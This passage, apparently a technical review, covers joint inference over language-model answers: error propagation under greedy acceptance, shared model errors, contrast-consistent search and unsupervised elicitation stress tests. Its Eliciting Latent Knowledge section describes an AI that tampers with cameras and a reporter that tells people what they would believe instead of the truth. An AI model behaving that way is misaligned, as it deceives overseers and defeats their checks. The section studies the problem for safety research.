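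Neville and Jensen found both kinds of error in artificial networks of 250 items where linked items tended to share a label. Gibbs sampling had high inference variance when the items formed large, sparsely linked groups and no labels were known. Separate runs could end with very different labels, depending on the random labels they started from. Loopy belief propagation handled missing labels better but had high inference bias in large, densely linked groups. It probably ended up labeling every item positive in some regions and every item negative in others. The journal version, *A bias/variance decomposition for models using collective inference* (2008), adds real data and again finds that inference can be a significant source of error.

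A language model's answers usually come without known labels, which is the condition where Gibbs sampling was least reliable. Running the inference several times from different starting points will reveal inference variance but not inference bias, because every run may make the same mistake.

In 2011, Xiang and Neville traced much of the propagation error in relational models to pseudolikelihood training, which causes the "bait and switch" problem described earlier, especially when few labels are known.

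The best-known case of drift is NELL, a program that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University started in January 2010 to collect facts from the web. It began with a few examples of each category, learned phrases that tended to surround them, used those phrases to find new members, and repeated the cycle. Constraints connected the categories. For example, something NELL had accepted as a city could not also become a person. These constraints slowed the spread of errors but did not stop it. The developers estimated that, over NELL's first 67 days, the share of newly added facts that were correct fell from about 90% in the first third of the period to 57% in the last third.

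NELL once classified "Internet cookies" as a baked good. It had read the sentence "I deleted my Internet cookies", so when it read "I deleted my files", it inferred that files were probably baked goods too. NELL apparently had no belief that contradicted the first mistake strongly enough to remove it, and the project's leader had to correct it by hand.

### Cautious inference

McDowell, Gupta and Aha (2009), in *Cautious Collective Classification*, argue that a joint method should give less influence to less certain labels. One of the two ways they describe, *cautious inference*, limits the effect of uncertain labels while the program is running. Gibbs sampling and belief propagation already do this, since they work with probabilities or random draws from them. Iterative classification normally doesn't, but a cautious version can ignore the least certain labels in the early passes and bring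 them in later.

*Cautious learning* changes the training instead. It addresses the same problem as stacking, but uses cross-validation to choose a setting that works well when the neighbours' labels are only estimates.

They expected caution to matter most when joint inference was most likely to cause errors that an ordinary classifier would not make. This happens when the items' own attributes predict labels poorly, because many estimated labels are then wrong. It also happens when links predict labels strongly, because each wrong label then has more influence. Experiments on artificial and real data supported both expectations.

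The degree of caution usually affected accuracy more than the choice of algorithm did. Cautious iterative classification did about as well as Gibbs sampling and ran much faster, while belief propagation did comparatively poorly on some kinds of data. For a language model's answers, this suggests starting with a simple method that initially leaves out doubtful answers, before trying a more elaborate one. The conditions that call for caution are common there too, since logical constraints link answers very strongly and people use joint inference mainly where the local scores are unreliable.

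A method can be cautious without passing on probabilities. *Empirical comparison of “hard” and “soft” label propagation for relational classification* compared methods that pass on definite labels with methods that pass on scores, and neither kind was better on all the data.

### The cost of a single wrong answer

Some systems use constraints so that they can ask a language model fewer questions. If the model has answered that records A and B describe the same paper, and that B and C do too, the system can conclude that A and C match without asking. Gui and Shen (2026), in *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?*, work out what happens when one of the accepted answers is wrong.

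A *greedy* procedure goes through the questions in some order. If the answers accepted so far imply the answer to the next question, it uses the implied answer without asking the model. Otherwise it asks the model and accepts the model's answer. It never changes an accepted answer. The final answers are always consistent with each other, no matter how many are wrong.

The *single-error damage* of a question is the number of final answers that are wrong if the model would answer only that question wrongly. If the order is random, we average the damage over all orders. The damage is zero when the procedure skips the question, because the model never answers it. For comparison, asking every question and leaving the answers unchanged gives a damage of 1.

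If the model gets each of $n$ questions wrong independently with a small probability $\varepsilon$, then

$$\text{expected number of wrong answers}\;\approx\;\varepsilon\sum_{a=1}^{n}D(a)$$

where $D(a)$ is the damage of question $a$. The approximation ignores cases with two or more errors. Gui and Shen prove that it is off by at most $1.5\,\varepsilon^2n^2(n-1)$. For 100 questions and a 1% error rate, that limit is about 149 wrong answers, more than the number of questions, so they use simulations to study realistic error rates.

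### Why simple implications do no harm on average

The statements "a whale is a shark", "a whale is a fish" and "a whale has gills" are all false, and two rules connect them: sharks are fish, and fish have gills. A model might wrongly accept the first statement and correctly reject the other two.

If the shark question comes first, the procedure accepts the model's wrong answer and infers that whales are fish and have gills, which makes three wrong answers. If either of the other questions comes first, the correct "no" implies that a whale is not a shark, so the procedure skips the shark question. In a random order, the shark question comes first one time in three, so the average number of wrong answers is 3 × 1/3 = 1.

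The same balance holds more generally. If accepting a wrong answer would change $k$ facts, including its own, then a correct answer about any of the other facts blocks it. The procedure accepts the mistake only if the question about it comes first among the $k$, which happens with probability $1/k$, so the average damage is again 1. Gui and Shen call this a *conservation law*. They prove it for all constraints that link only two answers, which covers every kind in the earlier table except transitivity. If the constraints alone determine a fact, the damage is zero because the procedure never asks about it.

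The damage varies widely around the average. A mistake that would change 50 facts usually does nothing, but one time in 50 it makes all 50 answers wrong. Asking the questions in a fixed order can also change the average. If the procedure always asks about sharks, then fish, then gills, it accepts every wrong "yes", which makes three answers wrong if the mistake is about sharks, two if it is about fish and one if it is about gills. In the reverse order, a wrong "yes" about sharks or fish does no damage.

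Wrong "no" answers spread in the opposite direction. If the animal is a shark, a wrong "no" about gills would force a "no" to both fish and shark, so asking about gills first is riskier. The better order therefore depends on which mistake the model tends to make. Macaw accepted almost every true statement but also many false ones, so a greedy system built on it should ask about general consequences before specific categories.

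### Why shared premises cost more

Rules with two or more premises can break this balance. Suppose that the system also has to ask the model about the general rules:

- If a whale is a fish, and fish have gills, then a whale has gills.
- If a whale is a fish, and fish have scales, then a whale has scales.

Suppose the model is wrong only about "a whale is a fish", a premise that both rules share. By itself, the mistake implies nothing about gills or scales. The procedure can reject the mistake only if it already has the right answers for both other parts of one of the rules, such as that fish have gills and that whales don't.

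The shared premise is one of five questions, so between zero and four questions come before it, each number with probability 1/5. The procedure blocks the mistake only if both of the other questions for at least one rule come before the shared premise. This is impossible with zero or one earlier question, happens one time in three with two, and always happens with three or four. The procedure therefore accepts the mistake with probability (1 + 1 + 2/3) / 5 = 8/15.

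If the procedure accepts the mistake, it gets three answers wrong, the shared premise and one more in each of the two rules. In each rule, the second error falls on whichever of the other two questions comes last. If that is the conclusion, the procedure infers that whales have gills. If it has already accepted that whales have no gills, it infers that fish have none. The average number of wrong answers caused by the mistake is 3 × 8/15 = 1.6.

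For $k$ rules with $s$ premises each, one of which they all share, the average damage is

$$D=(k+1)\int_0^1(1-u^s)^k\,du$$

Suppose we give each question a random time between 0 and 1 and ask the questions in order of time. If the shared premise has time $u$, all $s$ of a rule's other questions come earlier with probability $u^s$. The mistake remains if this happens for none of the $k$ rules, and it then makes $k+1$ answers wrong. With two premises per rule, the average number of wrong answers grows roughly with the square root of the number of rules and reaches about 28 for 1,024 rules. With three premises per rule, it reaches about 91 for the same number of rules.

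A mistake in any other question in this arrangement still has a damage of exactly 1. With 1,024 two-premise rules there are 2,049 questions, and the average damage is only 1.013. The extra risk is almost entirely in the shared premise, so checking that one answer carefully removes most of it. Gui and Shen suspect that damage in other sets of rules grows no faster than this, but they have not proved it.

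### Cutting a tree of matching records

Transitivity links three answers at once, so the conservation law doesn't cover it. Suppose a system has to find out which of eight citation records describe the same paper, and in fact they all do. The right answer is then "same" for all 28 pairs. If the model makes no mistakes, the procedure asks only seven questions, each of which joins two groups of records. Drawn as links between records, these questions form a *tree*, a network with exactly one path between any two records.

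If the model wrongly answers "different" to one of the seven questions, the tree falls into two parts. The procedure then treats every pair with one record in each part as different and skips any such pair it has not yet reached. If the parts contain $a$ and $b$ records, it gets $a\times b$ pairs wrong. Cutting off a single record gives 1 × 7 = 7 wrong pairs, while cutting the tree in half gives 4 × 4 = 16.

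A wrong answer to any of the other 21 questions does no damage, because the procedure doesn't include them. The total damage is the sum of the damage from cutting each link. The order of the questions determines the shape of the tree, and two extreme shapes have very different totals.

| Shape of the tree | Wrong pairs from cutting each link | Total | Average over 28 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star (every record linked to the same one) | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 49 | 1.75 |
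| Chain | 7, 12, 15, 16, 15, 12, 7 | 84 | 3 |

The last column is also the average number of links on the path between two records. A pair is lost when any link on its path is cut, so pairs further apart in the tree are at greater risk. When errors are rare, this average is the ratio of wrong pairs in the final result to wrong answers the model would give if asked about every pair. Gui and Shen call it the *amplification*.

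A *pivot* order first compares one record with all the others, which produces a star. Gui and Shen prove that no other order has lower amplification when every question is equally likely to get a wrong answer. They also studied random orders and the common practice of asking about the most similar pairs first.

| Order | Amplification for 100 records | As the number of records grows |
|---|---|---|
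| Pivot | 1.98 | Stays below 2 |
| Random | 9.7 | Grows roughly with its cube root |
| Most similar first, records spread over a square | 16.5 | Grows faster than for random order |
| Most similar first, records along a line | 33.7 | Grows to about a third of the number |

Asking about similar pairs first links each record to its near neighbours, so it takes many links to cross the collection. If the records lie along a line, this order produces the chain from the previous table, which is the worst possible shape.

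A wrong answer spreads in a similar way in sorting. Quicksort compares every item in a list with one chosen item, uses the results to split the list in two, and repeats this for each part. If two items belong ten places apart and the model compares them wrongly, the final list has ten pairs in the wrong order. Averaged over all the pairs, the amplification approaches 2 for long lists.

### What happens at higher error rates

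Gui and Shen simulated 100 records of one paper, with each answer wrong independently at a fixed rate. The table shows the share of pairs that the procedure wrongly separated, averaged over 200 runs.

| Wrong answers | Pivot order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9% | 8.2% |
| 5% | 9.4% | 32.0% |
| 10% | 17.4% | 45.8% |
| 20% | 33.5% | 60.4% |

A short calculation explains the pivot result at a 10% error rate. Most pairs are connected through the pivot by two answers. Both answers are right 81% of the time, and the records stay together. Exactly one is wrong 18% of the time, which separates them. If both are wrong, a later question may still reunite them. The predicted separation rate of about 18% agrees with the simulation.

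With a random order, a path often has many links and is likely to contain an error. The resulting answers are consistent but wrong for 45.8% of the 4,950 pairs, whereas asking the model about every pair and accepting the contradictions would leave only 10% wrong. Greedy acceptance therefore saves many questions but can make the answers less accurate.

### The test on citation data

The simulations assume that every question is equally hard. Gui and Shen also tested real answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model from 2024, on citation records from the Cora collection. They used 23 papers with at least 20 records each, giving 62,423 pairs in which both records described the same paper. The model wrongly answered "different" for 6.6% of these pairs. If it had made no mistakes, the procedure would have needed only 1,243 questions.

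| Order | Pairs wrong at the end | Wrong answers on the tree's links | Amplification with errors moved at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivot | 8.1% | 8.4% | 1.73 |
| Random | 15.3% | 8.6% | 3.55 |
| Most similar first | 5.7% | 2.2% | 3.48 |

As the theory predicts, the pivot order lost far fewer pairs than the random one at every error rate tested between about 1% and 20%. But asking about similar pairs first, which should have done badly, had the lowest loss. It did better than using the model's answers to all the questions, though its lead over the pivot order could be due to chance.

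The third column shows why. The model rarely failed to match two records that looked almost the same, so the questions used to build the tree were easy. When the researchers moved each paper's errors to randomly chosen pairs, this advantage disappeared and the amplification rose to twice that of the pivot order. In the real data, the tree's shape roughly doubled the damage, but its links were almost four times less likely to be wrong, which more than made up for it.

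When the records come from several papers, the model can also make a *false merge* by answering "same" for records of two different papers. Gui and Shen prove that one false merge damages only the answers about those two papers, however many others there are. In six groups of three or four similar papers, the model gave 2,290 wrong answers about 36,151 pairs. The pivot order ended with 2,603 wrong pairs, most-similar-first with 2,759, and random order with 3,347. Asking about similar pairs first caused the most false merges, since records of different papers can also look alike.

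### Using all the answers at once

In the greedy procedure, an early mistake can prevent the questions that would expose it. Gui and Shen compare this procedure with asking every question and then finding the consistent set of answers that changes the fewest of the original ones. That set is the most probable assignment when all the local scores are equally strong.

In the whale example, suppose the model wrongly accepts "a whale is a shark". The joint procedure can restore consistency by changing that answer or both of the others. It makes the fewest changes it can, so it corrects the mistake. If the model wrongly accepts "a whale is a fish", changing either that answer or the one about gills restores consistency, so the procedure chooses at random and the average damage is 1. If the only mistake is "a whale has gills", no rule is broken and the mistake stays. Over the three possible mistakes,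 the total damage is 2, compared with 3 for the greedy procedure in random order.

Joint inference has a much larger advantage with the constraints that make greedy acceptance risky. In the example with gills and scales, accepting that a whale is a fish would require changing an answer for each rule, while rejecting it changes only one answer, so the damage falls from 1.6 to 0. With eight matching records, keeping one wrong answer of "different" would require changing at least six others, so joint inference corrects that error too.

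The drawback is that the model has to answer every question, and finding the best set of answers may take a long time. The advantage can also disappear if the wrong answer has a very high score, as in the bat example.

### What theory says about recovery from noisy answers

Using all the answers at once helps only if enough of them bear on each judgment. In *Tight Error Bounds for Structured Prediction*, Globerson, Roughgarden and colleagues (2014) prove how the achievable accuracy depends on the shape of the network. Each item in their model has one of two labels. For every link between two items, the program receives a report on whether their labels match, which is wrong with a small probability $p$. It also receives a report on each item's own label, which may be little better than a guess. The reports on links resemble an entailment model's output or a language model's answers to questions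 such as "do these records match?", which can be wrong, rather than logical rules that are certain.

If the items form a long chain and the reports on single items are nearly useless, no method can recover most of the labels for any nonzero $p$, however small. The path between two distant items almost certainly contains a wrong report, and when several reports along it indicate a change of label, there is no way to tell which of them are correct.

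On a square grid, the lowest achievable share of wrong labels is proportional to $p^2$, where $p$ is the probability that a report is wrong. An item inside the grid has four links. If its neighbours' labels are correct and only one of the four reports is wrong, the majority still gives the right label. Two wrong reports produce a tie, which happens with probability $6p^2(1-p)^2$, or about 6 times in 10,000 when $p$ is 1%.

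Larger errors require more wrong reports. If every label in a connected region is wrong, at least half of the reports along its boundary must also be wrong, since otherwise reversing all the region's labels would fit the reports better. The probability of this falls rapidly as the boundary gets longer. Globerson and colleagues use this argument to show that a practical algorithm achieves an error proportional to $p^2$ when $p$ is below 1/39.

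The algorithm first finds the labels that best fit the links. The same labels all reversed would fit equally well, so it then chooses between the two versions by a majority vote of the reports on single items. In a simulated grid of 400 items where 40% of those reports were wrong and link errors were rare, the algorithm was nearly as accurate as the best possible method.

The questions that a greedy procedure asks form a tree, which has only one path between any two items, so every link is a point of failure. The grid has many paths between any two items. Leaving out redundant questions therefore removes protection against errors.

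Later work shows how reliable the links have to be. *Approximate Inference in Structured Instances with Noisy Categorical Observations* (2019) extends the analysis to labels with more than two values, where a report that two labels differ gives less information about what they are. When 10%, 15% or 20% of the items' own labels were wrong, the links stopped improving the result once 4%, 5% or 6% of the links, respectively, were wrong. *On the Fundamental Limits of Exact Inference in Structured Prediction* (2021) gives necessary conditions and sufficient conditions for the harder goal of recovering every label without error.

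These guarantees mostly assume that errors are independent. Globerson and colleagues can relax this by allowing links to have different error rates, and even by letting an adversary choose the values on the faulty links, as long as links become faulty at random. Their proof fails if errors tend to occur together, because a whole boundary may then be wrong at once.

In Gui and Shen's work, the damage from a given mistake doesn't depend on its cause. Splitting eight records into two groups of four always loses 16 pairs. But the estimates of total error and the proof that the pivot order is best assume that errors occur independently and at the same rate, and the citation test shows how much difference this assumption can make. A misconception that affects many of a model's answers violates the assumption more seriously, as the next section discusses.

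### Limiting the damage in practice

If the budget allows, researchers should ask every question, keep the original answers and correct them jointly. When new answers arrive, they should solve again from the original answers rather than the corrected ones, so that an early mistake can still be fixed.

When there are too many questions to ask them all, a pivot order is a safe default for matching records or ranking items. Another order is worth using if its questions are easy enough to make up for the longer paths in its tree. One can compare the two orders by multiplying the average path length in each tree by the model's error rate on that tree's links, measured on a sample with known answers.

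Extra questions are most useful where one mistake would do the most damage. Before accepting an answer that divides a group in half, the system can ask about two more pairs across the division and take the majority. If errors are independent and occur 10% of the time, this reduces the chance of a wrong division from 10% to 1.9%, because the first answer and at least one of the other two would have to be wrong. Extra questions are also useful for checking a premise that many rules share, although asking about it again in different words may only repeat the mistake.

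Doubtful links are best added last. Dallachiesa, Aggarwal and Palpanas (2014) point out in *Node Classification in Uncertain Graphs* that false links connect unrelated parts of a network and shorten the paths between items, so errors spread faster. One of their methods starts with only the most probable links and gradually adds weaker ones, with the cut-off chosen by accuracy on held-out labels. A system that gets its constraints from an entailment model could use that model's scores in the same way.

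Where possible, scores should not be rounded to true or false until the end, because rounding 0.55 to "true" loses the information that the answer may be wrong. If a method needs definite answers, it can treat the doubtful ones as missing in the early passes. Running the method with several question orders or starting points shows which judgments depend on those arbitrary choices, and a person can check these or leave them undecided. *Ensemble Learning for Relational Data* combines the predictions of several joint models to reduce the variance from inference as well as from training.

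## When a consistent set of answers is false

Wrong answers that come from one misconception can agree with each other and satisfy every constraint. Joint inference then has no basis for changing them, and it may change the correct answers that contradict them.

### From consistency to truth

The argument that a consistent set of answers is probably true has three premises:

1. The true answers satisfy all the constraints.
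2. The constraints rule out most false sets of answers.
3. Among the sets that remain, the model's probabilities favour the true one.

If the constraints are correct, the true answers satisfy them. How many false sets of answers they rule out depends on the task. For example, a task might have 100 pairs of statements, with exactly one true statement in each pair and no constraints linking the pairs. There are then 2¹⁰⁰ consistent sets of answers, only one of which is entirely true, and joint inference has only the model's probabilities to choose among them.

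People usually trust those probabilities because they expect the model to be right more often than wrong and its errors to be independent. Suppose a model gives five answers that bear on the same fact, each right with probability 0.7. If the errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.7^k\,0.3^{5-k}=0.309+0.360+0.168=0.837$$

or about 84%. If the five answers are copies of one answer, the majority is right only 70% of the time.

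Suppose a misconception affects 20% of the questions. Each answer to those questions is right only 10% of the time, while each answer to the others is right 85% of the time. Overall, a single answer is right 70% of the time, and the majority of five answers is right 78% of the time. Taking more answers never raises this above 80%, because it makes a wrong majority more likely on the questions the misconception affects.

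Philosophers have studied the same problem in witness testimony. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), and Erik Olsson, in *Against Coherence* (2005), argue that agreement among witnesses supports a story only if each witness is at least somewhat reliable and their errors are independent of one another.

For example, suppose there are ten equally likely suspects, and a witness names the guilty one 30% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If two independent witnesses name the same person, the probability that this person is guilty is 0.62. If the second witness copied the first, it is still 0.30. If both guessed at random, their agreement leaves it at 0.10. Both books also prove that, even with independent and equally reliable witnesses, no general measure of how well statements fit together guarantees that a better-fitting set is more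 likely to be true.

### How often models share mistakes

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether polling language models makes their answers more truthful. They drew 25 answers to each question from each of five open models. The yes-or-no questions covered general facts (BoolQ), common sense (Com2Sense), events after the models' training (Predict-the-Future) and expert knowledge (Humanity's Last Exam). Each cell shows the average accuracy of a single answer, then the accuracy of the majority answer.

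| Model | BoolQ | Com2Sense | Predict-the-Future | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61% → 61% | Not tested | 53% → 54% | 27% → 29% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74% → 80% | 63% → 39% | 50% → 49% | 10% → 12% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80% → 80% | 65% → 41% | 49% → 45% | 12% → 9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75% → 77% | 52% → 28% | 50% → 50% | 28% → 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 70% → 70% | 76% → 77% | 52% → 52% | 21% → 20% |

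Voting usually made little difference, and neither pooling all five models' votes nor weighting them by the models' stated confidence helped consistently. The question sets were small, with 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and 100 from each of the others, so the voting figures are uncertain by roughly ten points either way.

Shared errors alone can't easily explain the large drops in accuracy on Com2Sense. GPT-OSS-20B averaged 63%, but its majority answer was right only 39% of the time. Many of the wrong majorities must therefore have been narrow, and narrow majorities should often change from run to run. But when the researchers changed how randomly the models chose their words, only 1.5% of the majority answers on Com2Sense changed. The program may have counted the answers incorrectly.

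Two of the other sets could hardly have shown a gain. One covered future events, about which the models had no knowledge for a vote to bring out. The other, Humanity's Last Exam, consists of questions selected because leading models had failed them, which helps explain why these models did much worse than a coin toss.

The wrong answers are better evidence of shared errors. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a model's most common answer made up 65% to 87% of its wrong responses when that answer was wrong. Errors were more scattered on AIME, a harder competition, where the most common wrong answer made up 20% to 63% of wrong responses. When several models got the same MATH problem wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time.

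Models even agreed when there was nothing to know. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed them 10,000 strings of random characters and made them choose A, B, C or D. For some pairs of models, the choices had a correlation as high as 0.35. This experiment doesn't show how much of the models' agreement on real questions also comes from something other than shared knowledge.

They also tried a voting rule designed for cases where the majority is wrong. Under the *surprisingly popular* rule, people vote and predict the vote, and the answer that gets more votes than predicted wins. Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. 80% think it is and expect 95% to vote "yes". The other 20% know it isn't and expect 80% to vote "yes". The average prediction for "yes" is 92%, but only 80% vote for it, so the rule correctly selects "no".

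The rule works only if an informed minority expects to be outvoted, and the models rarely fitted that pattern. On Humanity's Last Exam, the answer the rule rejected was right 80% of the time, although an appendix to the paper describes the rule as a success on this set. On the other sets, reversing the rule did no better than chance.

Voting can improve accuracy without a separate way to check the answers, as Wang and colleagues found when it produced an 18-point gain on grade-school mathematics. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that voting helps only when such a check is available. Joint inference can also use the answers to related questions, but these add no independent evidence if the same misconception affects them.

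### When every label is reversed

Some constraints hold both when every answer is correct and when every answer is wrong. If exactly one statement in each pair is true, swapping "true" and "false" throughout still leaves one true statement per pair. Negation and equivalence constraints always hold after this swap. Mutual exclusion does too, unless both statements are false, in which case the swap makes both true. Likewise, reversing a correct ranking of mountains by height makes every comparison wrong without violating transitivity or asymmetry.

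Implications can rule out swapping true and false throughout. A whale is not a dog but is a mammal, which fits the rule that dogs are mammals. Reversing both answers makes the whale a dog that is not a mammal, which breaks the rule. An implication rules out the swap only when its "if" part is false and its "then" part is true. If there is no such implication, one known answer is enough to choose between a set of answers and its reverse. When the questions fall into separate groups with no constraints between them, each group can be reversed independently and needs its own known answer.

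*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) suggests a way to choose which of two groups of statements is the true one without any known answers. Suppose a method puts "cats are mammals" and "sharks are mammals" in opposite groups, so that exactly one of them is true. Joining them with "and" then gives a false statement, and joining them with "or" gives a true one. The group containing "cats are mammals and sharks are mammals" is therefore the false group.

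This test requires the model to handle "and" correctly, and it only distinguishes a set of labels from its exact reverse. Labels that record what some other person believes could also pass. Burns and colleagues did not use the test in their experiments. They reported the accuracy of either the labels or their reverse, whichever matched the true labels better, so the reported accuracy on a test set could not fall below 50%.

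### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues tested *contrast-consistent search*, a method meant to find what a model has learned without relying on its answers. The method applies the negation constraint to the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text.

1. *Write each question with both answers.* For example, "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".

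2. *Record the activations for both texts.* The program subtracts the average for all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. This removes most of the difference that comes from the words "yes" and "no" themselves.

3. *Train a probe.* A *probe* is a small classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a probability $p$ that the text is true.

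Training adjusts the probe to minimise

$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p(x_i^+)-(1-p(x_i^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x_i^+),\,p(x_i^-)\}^2\Big)$$

where $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ are the "Yes" and "No" texts for question $i$. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second keeps the probe from simply giving 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25. Reversing the first pair to 0.1 and 0.9 also gives 0.01, so the loss doesn't indicate which answer is true.

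Across five models and ten data sets, the probe averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one answer. A probe trained on true labels reached 83.7%. When trained only on product reviews, the original probe still averaged 71.8% on the other data sets.

Burns and colleagues then put absurd answers in front of the questions, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Putting correct answers in front of the questions had a similar effect, so the extra text may have confused the model. The result therefore may not be evidence that the probe finds knowledge the model isn't showing.

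A simpler method, *principal component analysis* (PCA), did almost as well. PCA finds the direction in which data vary most. Burns and colleagues applied it to the differences between the "Yes" and "No" activations and used that direction to label the questions. Its average accuracy was 70.1%, although it does not use the negation constraint, the rule that the two probabilities add up to 1. The constraint therefore contributed little beyond the pairing of the texts.

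### Why other features pass the same test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that the loss doesn't single out truth. Take any yes-or-no property $h$ of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, with $h=1$ for yes and $h=0$ for no. Let the probe give $h$ to the "Yes" text and $1-h$ to the "No" text. The loss for each question is then

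$$[h-(1-(1-h))]^2+\min\{h,\,1-h\}^2=0$$

which is the lowest possible.

Their other theorem shows that any probe's answers to any subset of the questions can be reversed without changing the loss. Reversing an answer means replacing both probabilities with one minus their value, so that 0.8 and 0.3 become 0.2 and 0.7. The first term is 0.01 either way. The second term needs a small correction, because the original version slightly favours low probabilities. This is the problem of reversed labels again, but for one question at a time, because contrast-consistent search has no constraints between questions.

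These proofs show that such labels are possible, but they don't show that training will find them. A probe that takes a weighted sum of activations can't represent every property of a question. Among the properties it can represent, the one it finds depends mostly on how strongly the model represents each, so the probe can find a salient feature instead of truth.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on the language model Chinchilla with positive and negative film reviews. They added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. The unsupervised methods then did no better than chance at labelling the reviews. PCA and a clustering method separated the prompts by the added word instead, and so did many of the 50 runs of contrast-consistent search.

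In a more realistic test, the researchers described a character called Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and added a sentence giving Alice's opinion of each review, which they picked at random. The methods labelled the reviews by Alice's opinion. The researchers caution that the probe may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in the proposed answer matched the one in her opinion, which doesn't require representing anyone's beliefs.

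A third test asked for a text's topic and gave no opinion on the text itself. Instead, earlier examples showed that Alice, who dislikes capitalism, answers wrongly whenever the topic is a company. Nearly half of the runs of contrast-consistent search predicted Alice's wrong answers for texts about companies but did well on other topics. The other unsupervised methods usually gave the right answers. A model fine-tuned to follow instructions was harder to mislead. The film-review test had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to produce a similarly clear effect in that model.

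A classifier trained on true labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations contained the right answers. The difficulty was finding them without labels.

Farquhar and colleagues expect that adding more constraints would exclude features such as "Banana" but not other people's beliefs, because those beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own knowledge. Burns suggested in 2022 that a model may have only a few features of this kind, so people could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, since predicting text from the internet requires tracking the beliefs of many groups and individuals. Even if the list is short, people need questions whose answers they already know, and on which the candidates differ, to choose from it.

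### Answers that a human would believe

A consistent set of false answers is hardest to rule out when it matches what the people checking it believe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a program trained to predict what cameras will show after a series of actions. Another program chooses actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that the footage looks good whatever really happens. The predictor may contain the information that the cameras were tampered with, even though the footage doesn't show it.

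Suppose someone trains a third program, a *reporter*, to answer questions using the predictor's internal state, with correct answers supplied for situations that people fully understand. A direct translator, which reports what the predictor represents, answers all the training questions correctly. So does a human simulator, which, according to *Prizes for ELK proposals*, translates only the observations and then fills in the rest by reasoning as a person would.

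A model that reports the truth and one that simulates a person's beliefs give different answers only when the person would be wrong. If a thief replaces a diamond with a convincing photograph, the simulator answers that the diamond is safe, nobody has entered and the camera is working. These answers are consistent, and each can be predicted from the others. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that removing every mistake from the training answers doesn't solve the problem. If people's beliefs about all the training questions are correct, both models give the same answers, so training doesn't favour reporting the truth over simulating beliefs.

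The Alignment Research Center, which published the original report, offered prizes for ways to rule out the simulator. One idea was to reward a reporter whose answers change more when the predictor's internal state changes, since a simulator would depend mainly on the footage. The center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A simulator could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the footage. Its answers would then vary with the internal state without reflecting what really happened.

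This is a worst-case argument, and nobody has shown that training produces a complete human simulator. It is easier to test a milder version, in which a language model's labels follow the opinion of someone mentioned in the prompt.

### Stress tests from February 2026

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* tests bootstrapping, contrast-consistent search, PCA and probes trained on easier questions, but not Internal Coherence Maximization itself. The tests use Llama 3.1 base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on data with three problems that earlier benchmarks mostly lacked.

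*Salient features.* In the first test, each GSM8K problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution. The researchers added an irrelevant feature to one of the two, chosen at random.

| Feature | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor is said to agree with its answer | A fall of more than 10 percentage points |
| Extra punctuation | A change of less than 5 points |
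| Past or future tense | A change of less than 2 points |

The methods were robust to superficial changes in style, such as punctuation, but were much more likely to produce answers that matched a professor's opinion. Nobody knows in advance which features of a new data set will affect the answers as the professor's opinion did.

A second test used political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, each labelled separately for factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt was about whether a statement was left-wing, every method's labels matched political leaning better than accuracy. When it was about whether the statement was factually correct, the same was true of every method except ensembles of PCA probes. The 8-billion-parameter model may have lacked the information to judge many of the claims, which would make the labels more likely to follow political leaning.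 A user who saw only the labels would have no sign that they matched political leaning better than accuracy.

The same thing happened with online comments. When the prompt asked which comments were sexually explicit, the labels from every method except bootstrapping matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better.

Unbalanced data should be particularly difficult for contrast-consistent search. Many useful tasks involve looking for rare problems, so almost all of their training examples have the same label. If every claim in the training set is correct, every text ending in "True" is true and every text ending in "False" is false. Subtracting each group's average then removes the difference between true and false along with the difference between the words.

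On mathematics solutions, contrast-consistent search and PCA got significantly worse when all the training solutions were correct. But when all of them were incorrect, both methods did at least as well as with balanced data. The reasoning that predicts the first result also predicts a loss in the second case, so it can't be the whole explanation.

The other task was to distinguish safe sequences of computer commands from ones that downloaded and ran malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A probe trained only on labelled comparisons of numbers scored 0.87 with the larger model and 0.67 with the smaller one, although contrast-consistent search could reach 0.75 with the smaller model when the data was balanced.

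In this test, a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones, so a method could score well partly by detecting which model wrote the commands.

*Questions without a definite answer.* The researchers mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, such as that the law should recognise the right to bear arms as fundamental. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones and middling scores to opinions. They measured this with

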